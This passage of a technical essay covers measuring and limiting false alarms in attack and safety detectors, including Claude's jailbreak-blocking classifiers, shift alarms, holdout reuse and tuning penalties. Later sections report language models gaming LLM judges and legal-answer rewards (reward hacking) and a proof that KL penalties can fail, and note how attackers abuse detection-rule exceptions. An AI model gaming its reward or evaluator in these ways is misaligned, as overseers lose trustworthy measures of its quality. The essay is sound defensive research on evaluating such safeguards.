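The method is less useful when attacks are common compared with flags. If 0.88% of conversations contain harassment, the base rate mentioned above, and a harassment detector flags 1% of them, its FPR could be anything from 0.12%, if it catches all the harassment, to 1.0%, if it catches none. Similarly, if a very strict detector flags 0.05% of traffic and up to 0.1% could be malicious, its FPR is at most 0.05% but could be zero. In both cases, reviewing a few hundred of the flagged inputs narrows the range by giving an estimate of v, the share of flags that are real attacks. The FPR is then q(1 − v)/(1 − π).

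A silent run also gives a poor estimate of the false-positive rate if the traffic changes at launch. A company that tests its detector on chat and then launches an email assistant has measured the rate on the wrong traffic. Blocking can also change what people send. Someone whose harmless request is blocked may try it five more times, and each attempt adds a false alarm that the silent run didn't include.

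### Refusals on Claude's production traffic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published measurements of this sort for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These detectors are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

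*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds on two public datasets, WildChat and OR-Bench (harmless prompts that models tend to refuse). Its thresholds were the ones that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within three limits, the strictest of which was a 0.5-percentage-point increase on multi-turn WildChat conversations. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers then raised the refusal rate by 0.38 points, within that limit. That increase is about 19 conversations, with an exact confidence interval of 0.23% to 0.59%.

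That figure is for classifiers covering chemical weapons. The same method with a different list of rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues note that refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so a chemist would see more false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the next version silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this version, a linear probe that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. A silent run of such a system has to record the final decision, since the first stage alone would suggest a rate over a hundred times too high.

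They compare production refusal rates for four systems:

| System | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% |

The thresholds for the first two systems were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Their refusal rates in production were lower than that, unlike the rates of the jailbreak detectors calibrated on Dolly. This may be partly because WildChat comes from real users. Claude's production traffic may also contain more of some harmless kind of input, such as coding, that these classifiers rarely flag than WildChat does.

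Cunningham and colleagues present their 2026 false-positive rate of 0.05% as a large improvement on the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But they report 0.073% for the previous generation, so most of the difference seems to come from something other than the new design. The units may also differ, since the 2025 rate is per conversation and the 2026 rate is a share of queries. If a conversation contained ten queries and false alarms were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.5% per conversation.

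Each of these refusal rates is an upper limit on the FPR, because some of the refused requests may have been real attempts to get weapons information. Excluding those attempts could only lower the number of false alarms, and attacks are too rare to change the denominator much.

### Reweighting an old benign set

Developers sometimes have labelled benign data from one source and only unlabelled traffic from the target. Importance weighting tries to combine them by giving more weight to the labelled inputs that are more common in the target. The weight of an input x is

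w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

where p_target and p_source are its frequencies in the two populations. The estimated FPR is the average of w(x) over the labelled benign set, counting zero for every input that the detector doesn't flag.

Suppose a labelled set is 90% chat and 10% code, the target's benign traffic is half chat and half code, and the detector has an FPR of 0.1% on chat and 2% on code. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for chat and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for code. The unweighted FPR is 0.29%, and the weighted FPR is 1.05%, which is correct for the target if chat and code in the labelled set resemble chat and code in the target.

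Large weights make an estimate less precise, because the estimate then depends heavily on a few inputs. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, 1,000 inputs have an effective sample size of 360, so the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 360 equally weighted inputs.

If 30% of the target traffic is email and the labelled set contains none, the weight for email is 0.3 divided by zero, which is undefined. A program may not report an error, because it has no emails to compute a weight for, and will estimate the FPR on only the other 70% of the traffic. The correct weights would then average 0.7 instead of 1, but many programs remove this warning sign by rescaling the weights to average 1.

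Developers can't compute the frequencies directly for real text, so they usually train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and turn its scores into weights. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how this can fail without any visible error. The study used weights between 0.1 and 10 to adjust conformal thresholds for four safety classifiers. For three of them, the second classifier separated the two samples perfectly, and every calibration input received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they had no effect, but the effective sample size was the full 300, which would normally look like a very good result.

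One cause is that the text representations had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, far too many to fit reliably with a few hundred examples. To check one classifier, Leong randomly split a single benign dataset into a pretend source and a pretend target. The second classifier told them apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did hardly better than guessing on new data. Testing the second classifier on held-out inputs therefore helps reveal weights that reflect noise.

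Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions increased how often the conformal method's set of possible labels included the true one, from 55.5% to 88.5% of cases for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the target of 90%. But these tests used harmless prompts for calibration and harmful ones afterwards, so they show that the weights began to have an effect, not that they can correct a false-positive rate.

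### Estimating errors without labels

Other methods estimate a detector's error rate from its own scores. One of these, average confidence, assumes the scores are accurate probabilities. If a detector flags 100 inputs with an average score of 0.95, the estimate is about five false alarms.

Average confidence can badly underestimate the share of an attack detector's flags that are false, because the training data often contain about as many attacks as benign examples. A score of 0.95 then means that such an input is 19 times as common among attacks as among benign inputs. In traffic where one input in 10,000 is malicious, an input with that score has only about a 0.2% chance of being an attack. The estimate from average confidence would be that 5% of flags with that score are false, when about 99.8% are.

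Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), depends less on the exact values of the scores. Developers measure the detector's error rate on labelled data, say 4%, and find the confidence level that 4% of those inputs fall below, say 0.8. If 11% of the new inputs fall below 0.8, ATC estimates an error rate of 11%. This counts every decision below the cut-off as wrong and every other decision as correct. On the labelled data, as many correct decisions fall below the cut-off as wrong ones fall above it, so these miscounts cancel. The estimate is good if they still roughly cancel on the new data. It will be too low if the detector is confident about its new mistakes, as the essay detector in *DACTYL* was.

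Agreement-on-the-line uses several classifiers to predict accuracy on new data. For many image datasets, if classifiers' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on old data, after a standard rescaling, the points fall on a nearly straight line. Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that in such cases the rate at which pairs of classifiers agree follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

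The method assumes that accuracy follows a line and that the classifiers don't all make the same mistakes. Tuned detectors may break both assumptions. Markers A and B had the same FPR on the tuning set but not on external data, so no single line could predict both. And if detectors trained on the same data all learned to treat emails as attacks, they will all flag harmless emails and agree perfectly.

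The false-positive rate (FPR) can't be estimated from unlabeled traffic without assumptions. Suppose a detector flags 3% of a service's traffic. If all the flagged inputs are attacks, the FPR is zero, and if the traffic contains no attacks, it is 3%. The inputs and scores could be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate in both, and it will be wrong by at least 1.5 percentage points in one of them. To rule out one of the cases, developers need more information, such as a limit on how common attacks are.

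### A test on radar

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how much that information can matter in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, a comparison using neural networks that look for ships and buoys in radar echoes from the sea. They had 71 groups of recordings from different hours and sea conditions. They trained each of eight detectors on one group, estimated its error rate on each of the other 70, and checked the resulting 560 estimates against the true labels.

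Their summary measure is the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, with equal weight for each range of true error rates, so that rare but severe failures count fully. For the task of deciding whether an object is present, the results were:

| Method | What it uses as the estimated error rate | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | How far the average confidence falls short of 100% | 32.2 |
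| Score reweighting | Old errors, weighted by how common each range of scores is in the new data | 32.0 |
| Difference of confidences | Old error rate plus the fall in average confidence | 31.5 |
| ATC | Share of new inputs below the confidence cut-off | 27.1 |
| Optimal transport | Distance from the detector's outputs to the class proportions in its training data | 3.8 |
| Optimal transport with a cut-off | Share of inputs whose part of that distance is large | 2.2 |

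The first four methods were least accurate when the detectors were failing badly, and they mostly underestimated the number of errors. The detectors still assigned high confidence to many of their wrong decisions.

Zang and colleagues developed the last two methods, which, unlike the others, assume that objects are as common in the new data as in the training data. If a detector then reports far too many objects, some of the reports must be wrong. Zang and colleagues prove that the true error rate is at least the distance between the predicted and true class proportions. With two classes, that distance is |q − π|, so a detector that flags 3% of traffic when 0.1% is malicious has an error rate of at least 2.9%, in line with the flag-rate calculation above.

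The assumption suits radar, where Zang and colleagues considered it reasonable that the mix of objects would stay about the same, but it's usually false for attack detectors. If half of the training examples were attacks, the optimal-transport estimate would be calculated as if half of the live traffic were attacks too. A detector that confidently flagged 3% of the traffic would then get an estimated error rate of about 47%. Developers could replace the training proportions with a realistic π, but with that π they could calculate the range for the FPR directly from the flag rate.

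Label-free estimators therefore add little for most attack detectors. When attacks are very rare and flags are not, the flag rate is already close to the FPR. When attacks are common enough to skew that estimate, reviewing a few hundred flagged inputs is more reliable than using a label-free estimator, which assumes that confidence means the same thing on new data.

### Checks that continue after launch

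An estimate made before launch goes out of date as traffic changes. Developers can watch for this by comparing recent scores with an earlier sample. Leong tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores and that of a fixed reference sample. He set the alarm level from 50 benign streams with no change in them.

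The main experiment had 800 test streams, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from a different collection. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching control stream without the change. By this standard, 694 streams (86.8%) had valid detections. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 inputs on average to sound. It also sounded in 45 of the 800 control streams (5.6%). Leong points out that the 5.6% isn't an independent estimate, because the control prompts also appeared in the streams used to set the alarm level.

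A false alarm rate of 5.6% per 500 inputs would be too high for a busy service. A million inputs a day make 2,000 streams of that length, so operators would get over 100 shift alarms a day even if the traffic did not change. They would have to set the alarm level so that false alarms stay rare over a much longer period.

The changes in this experiment were also extreme. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, so the test shows how quickly the alarm detects a flood of attacks, not how well it detects a new kind of benign input. Leong's test with mixed benign traffic is closer to the second case. When harmless prompts came from five sources, including creative writing and code, the share of streams that set off the alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on a representative mixture lowered that share to 2.6%.

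Leong counts these as false alarms because the prompts were harmless. But for a developer worried about the false-positive rate, the alarm should go off when the mix of benign inputs changes. One safety classifier classified 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those prompts from the mixture as probably mislabelled, but if many of them were harmless, a service that started to attract novelists would have had a serious false-alarm problem.

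Small changes are harder to detect. In one of Leong's simulations, the shifted inputs had to make up 20% of the traffic before the alarm caught at least 80% of the changes. When the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, only one more score in a thousand crosses the threshold, which is too few to detect in a window of 100 scores.

The flag rate is much better for this purpose. A service with 100,000 benign inputs a day and an FPR of 0.1% expects about 100 false alarms a day, and the daily count would usually vary between 80 and 120 by chance. If the FPR doubles, the count rises to about 200, which is obvious within a day. Reviewers can then read some flagged inputs to see whether the cause is a wave of attacks or a new kind of harmless request.

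| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | Labelled benign inputs from the target | They are an independent random sample, and the detector is fixed | Repeated templates, changed traffic, or a sample that developers also used for tuning |
| Conformal threshold | Labelled benign inputs kept out of tuning | Old and new benign inputs are exchangeable | One small calibration set can give nearly twice the target FPR |
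| Neyman–Pearson threshold | The same, but more of them | Independent inputs from the same population | Misses more attacks, and gives no protection if traffic changes |
| Silent running | Unlabelled live traffic and a limit on the malicious share | Traffic stays similar after launch | Common attacks make the range wide, and users may change what they send |
| Importance weighting | Labelled benign inputs from elsewhere and unlabelled traffic | The labelled set contains every kind of target input | Weights are undefined for missing kinds, and hard to estimate for text |
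| ATC | A labelled set and unlabelled traffic | Confidence is related to errors in the same way on both | Confident mistakes make the estimate too low |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Several detectors, a labelled set and unlabelled traffic | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Detectors that share the same mistakes agree with one another |
| Optimal transport | Unlabelled traffic and the class proportions | The proportions are right for the new traffic | Training sets contain far more attacks than live traffic |
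| Shift alarm | A reference sample and live scores | The reference covers normal variation | Misses small changes, and doesn't measure the FPR |

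## How can the tuning be kept from exploiting its benign set?

The simplest protection against selection error is a final benign set, which developers put aside before tuning and score once, with the finished detector. The exact interval then applies without correction. A developer who finds a high false-positive rate on this set before launch has to tune the detector again, and then needs new data to check the result.

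It is hard to check a hold-out set only once. Kramár and colleagues did not intend to use their test data to make decisions, but they selected their final probe after comparing test results. Developers could instead collect a new set after each check, but 20 rounds of 3,000 benign inputs would require 60,000. Several methods let developers reuse one hold-out set by limiting what they learn from it.

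### Reusing a hold-out set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a program called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the hold-out data. Applied to false-positive rates, it works like this:

1. Choose a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B, and add a little random noise to T.
2. For each candidate detector, compute the FPR on the tuning set and on the hold-out set.
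3. If the two rates differ by less than the noisy tolerance plus some fresh noise, report the rate on the tuning set.
4. Otherwise, report the hold-out rate with noise added, draw new noise for the tolerance, and reduce B by one.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

If the two rates agree, that is all developers learn. The noise hides the effect of any single hold-out example, so developers can't gradually fit the detector to those examples.

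Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data with 10,000 random features and random labels, where no classifier can do better than 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary hold-out set of 10,000 examples both to help choose 500 features and to score the resulting classifier, the measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

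The experiment's tolerance of four percentage points is far too loose for most attack detectors, because the program could report an FPR of 0% for a detector that flags 3% of the hold-out set. A tighter tolerance needs much more data. To check 1,000 candidates to within one point with 95% confidence, the theorem's constants require about 170 million hold-out inputs for each unit of the budget B. Dwork and colleagues say that the parameter values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, but the guarantee doesn't cover smaller samples. Developers can save some of the budget by using the one-sided version, which reacts only when the hold-out FPR is higher than the tuning-set FPR.

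SparseValidate, a simpler method in the same paper, suits strict limits better. It gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of failures. Suppose developers test up to 100 candidates, learn only whether each one raised any false alarms on the hold-out set, and must stop after the third failure. Depending on the answers, they could test any of 166,750 different detectors, so k is 166,750. The corrected upper limit for a candidate that passes, (3 + ln k)/n, is then about 15/n. Without the stopping rule, k would be about 2^100 and the limit about 72/n. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, the developers therefore need about 15,000 benign inputs with the rule and 72,000 without it.

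*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method for competitions in which contestants submit predictions repeatedly. The method reports a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a minimum step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Contestants therefore can't learn from small changes that are probably noise.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder by submitting many random lists of labels, keeping those that scored above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the combined list seemed much better than chance, though it was no better than guessing on other data. On the Ladder, its score was only slightly too good. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality competition. The rankings hardly changed, which shows that the Ladder does little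 harm to honest contestants, but the competition had little overfitting for it to prevent.

In detector tuning, the score would be the reward. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step requires an improvement of at least one standard error. It relies on a normal approximation, which Blum and Hardt consider reasonable when the error rate isn't too close to zero, so the approximation is doubtful for an FPR of 0.1%. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the sample needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts sharing the hold-out set. Ten search programs that each kept their own best score would therefore need about ten times as many examples as one.

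### Correcting for the number of candidates

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a detector as a series of statistical tests. Developers first fix a list of N candidates without looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, they compute the probability that it would raise as few false alarms as it did, or fewer, if its true FPR were equal to the limit α. They keep every candidate for which this probability is at most δ/N, where δ is the accepted risk of error. The probability that any kept candidate has a true FPR above α is then at most δ, so developers may pick whichever one catches the most attacks, even if they use the same data to decide.

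Suppose that α is 0.1%, δ is 5%, and developers have 20,000 benign inputs. Their 1,000 candidates are ten detectors with 100 possible thresholds each:

| Correction | False alarms allowed | Chance that a candidate with a true FPR of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (valid for one candidate) | 12 | 79% |
| For ten detectors, testing thresholds in order | 9 | 46% |
| For all 1,000 candidates | 4 | 3% |

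With the full correction and 20,000 benign inputs, a detector that comfortably meets the limit will nearly always fail. Restoring its chance of passing to 79% would take about 70,000 inputs.

The middle row uses fixed-sequence testing, which requires a much smaller correction. Developers start with a detector's strictest threshold, move to looser ones, and stop at the first failure. They only need to correct for the ten starting points, not for the number of thresholds. The order must not depend on the calibration data. Going from strictest to loosest is the obvious choice, because a stricter threshold can never raise more false alarms than a looser one.

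Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the method to several limits at once. A developer could use this to require that a detector meet its limit on chat, code and email separately. Each source would then need its own large sample.

These methods treat the detector as a black box, so they should work in security, but their published tests did not use security data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used images and medical tables, although one of their tasks, detecting inputs unlike the training data, also involves limiting a false-alarm rate. None of the methods reduces coverage error if the hold-out set comes from the same narrow sources as the tuning set.

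### Making broad markers expensive

To reduce coverage error, developers have to change the data behind the reward, the reward itself, or both. One option is to replace the average FPR with the FPR on the worst benign source:

R = TPR − λ · max(FPR₁, FPR₂, …).

For example, marker B might catch more attacks than marker A but flag 12% of external data. If developers add 500 external prompts to 9,500 from the old sources, B's average FPR is only 0.7%, and at λ = 10 it still has the higher reward, 0.88 against 0.79. If each marker is scored on its worst source instead, A gets 0.75 and B gets −0.25. Adding the external data doesn't change the choice under the average because it makes up only 5% of the prompts.

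A small or badly labelled source can dominate the worst-source reward. In a source with 20 prompts, one false alarm means an FPR of 5%, which lowers the reward by 0.5 at λ = 10. Developers should set a minimum size for each source and check the labels of flagged prompts. The reward also omits false alarms on sources that nobody collected. The closest test of this reward on a security detector is the AlphaEvolve search for Gemini probes, which minimised the largest of five weighted errors, but Kramár and colleagues didn't compare this with minimising an average.

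Another option is to charge for every flag on a large unlabelled corpus, such as a million documents from many sources. If q is the share of the corpus that the detector flags and μ is the price, the reward becomes

R′ = TPR − λ·FPR − μ·q.

As in a silent run, most flags are false alarms, so nobody has to label them. If the corpus resembles the external data, the penalty reverses the choice between the two markers:

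| | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without the penalty (λ = 10) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Flag rate on the corpus | 0.5% | 12% |
| Reward with the penalty (μ = 10) | 0.74 | −0.26 |

In this case any μ above about 1.3 is enough. If only a tenth of the corpus resembles the external data and the rest resembles the tuning set, the flag rates are 0.14% and 1.29%, and μ has to exceed 13.

The penalty also discourages catching attacks that are in the corpus. If a share π of the corpus is malicious and the detector catches these attacks as often as the known ones, the effective weight on recall drops from 1 to 1 − μπ. With μ = 10, the weight is still 0.99 if one document in 1,000 is an attack, but it falls to zero if one in ten is, and the reward then no longer favours catching attacks. So a corpus of ordinary web pages is more suitable than a collection of reported emails.

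When two markers earn about the same reward, developers can also choose the one that flags less of the corpus. With 200 known attacks, a TPR of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a reward difference of 0.02 means little. This rule wouldn't have rejected marker B, whose reward was higher by 0.15. The case for the flag-rate penalty and the tie-break rests on this arithmetic, not on experiments with detectors.

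### Deciding when to stop

Stopping tuning early can reduce the damage. Developers can regularly score the current detector on an external benign set not used in the reward, and keep the last version before the external FPR began to rise. Choosing among 20 versions this way causes only a little selection error, but the final measurement still needs a different external source.

They can also track whether the reward and external performance still move together. Two studies from 2026 tried this on language models in training. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained models to write summaries that another language model, the judge, would score highly. With GPT-4 as judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. Their method raises an alarm when the correlation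 falls unusually far compared with an initial calibration period. It did so at the fourth checkpoint, and across all their experiments the median warning came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

Akter and colleagues use a stress test that changes an answer's format but keeps its meaning, such as by turning paragraphs into bullet points. If the score depends more on format than on content, the model is probably exploiting the judge. Adding this test to their other checks raised the F1 for detecting this exploitation from 0.694 to 0.734. A detector developer could similarly rewrite benign prompts in another style and check whether the scores change.

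Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because it stopped giving an answer in the required form. Besides a rolling correlation between the reward and correctness, they tracked a "regret gap",

gap = (gain in reward) − α · (gain in true performance),

where α is a scaling factor estimated from the first tenth of training. The gap ended at about 1.1. With α = 1, moving from marker A to marker B would give a gap of 1.15, the same as the earlier difference in their discrepancies.

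Both measures have weaknesses. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment the correlation stayed near zero, so there was no clear fall to trigger a warning. The gap works only if reward and performance move together at the start. If they don't, α is close to zero and the gap is little more than the gain in reward.

A falling correlation doesn't prove harm either. In the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, the correlation among candidates scoring above m shrinks in proportion to 1/m while the goal keeps improving. This happens because strong selection leaves only candidates with similar scores, and noise matters more among those. The external FPR is therefore a better signal for when to stop tuning a detector, though the correlation can serve as an early hint.

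### Staying close to the starting point

Developers of language models often limit over-optimisation by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. They hope the reward model remains accurate for behaviour close to the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

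Suppose the original model's answers get undeserved bonuses with a heavy-tailed distribution, where a bonus exceeds t with probability 1/t². If the model changes so that one answer in 100 has a bonus above 1,000, its average reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If one answer in 100,000 has a bonus above a million, the average again rises by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. The model can therefore gain a large reward with almost no KL penalty by changing very few answers, and the new answers needn't be any better.

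With a light tail, where the probability of a bonus above t is e^(−t), the same two changes give a divergence of about 10, so the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

They found little sign of heavy tails in two real reward models. They also searched for text that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best text they found in place of 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. The failure described by the theorem is therefore possible, but they did not observe it. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

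A detector's reward has a maximum, which rules out the extreme version of this failure. But a distance penalty can fail for detectors in another way if developers measure the distance on the tuning set. Replacing marker A with marker B changes at most 0.2% of the decisions on benign tuning examples and at least 11.5% of those on external data, so the most damaging change looks tiny on the tuning set. Measuring the distance on a broad unlabelled corpus would reveal the change, for much the same reason that the flag-rate penalty does.

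### Exceptions that nobody removes

Pushing false alarms down too hard can let new attacks through. When an analyst adds an exception to a rule that fires on a harmless program, the reward goes up, and recall on known attacks drops only if one of them fits the exception. An attacker who learns of the exception can then design a new attack to fit it.

In SigmaHQ's public rules, analysts added exceptions about five times as often as they removed them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number of exceptions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

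An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Of those that analysts removed, about half were removed within six months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because analysts review a rule when it fires, and an exception suppresses the alert that might have led someone to reconsider the exception. Exceptions lasted about as long in rules that were the only ones covering a type of attack as in other rules (p = 0.49 for a difference), so analysts don't seem to review the riskiest exceptions first.

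Many of the exceptions are easy to abuse. A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of the file names and paths they list just by choosing a file name. Some exceptions accept any path that ends in a certain way, so an attacker can recreate that ending inside a temporary folder. Another 33.0% of the listed names and paths point to protected locations, where an attacker would first need higher privileges.

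These figures come from an automatic test that compares successive versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 cases blind and found that 48 of 58 detected narrowings were real, while another 27 cases were too unclear to judge. The test also misses some kinds of narrowing, such as replacing two named programs with a whole folder, so the true imbalance may be larger. The data come from a public repository, not a working security system, and don't show that attackers have used any of these gaps. But many organisations copy the rules, along with exceptions for software they may never have run.

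Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exception a review date and warning analysts when they are narrowing the only rule for a type of attack. They would start a review with the 12.3% of listed paths that are both broad and open to anyone, and leave alone the 18.4% that are narrow and need special privileges. They haven't tested whether these steps work. Developers who tune rules automatically could also modify some known attacks to fit each new exception, where an attacker could do the same, and include the modified attacks when measuring the TPR. An exception that lets attacks through would then lower the reward.
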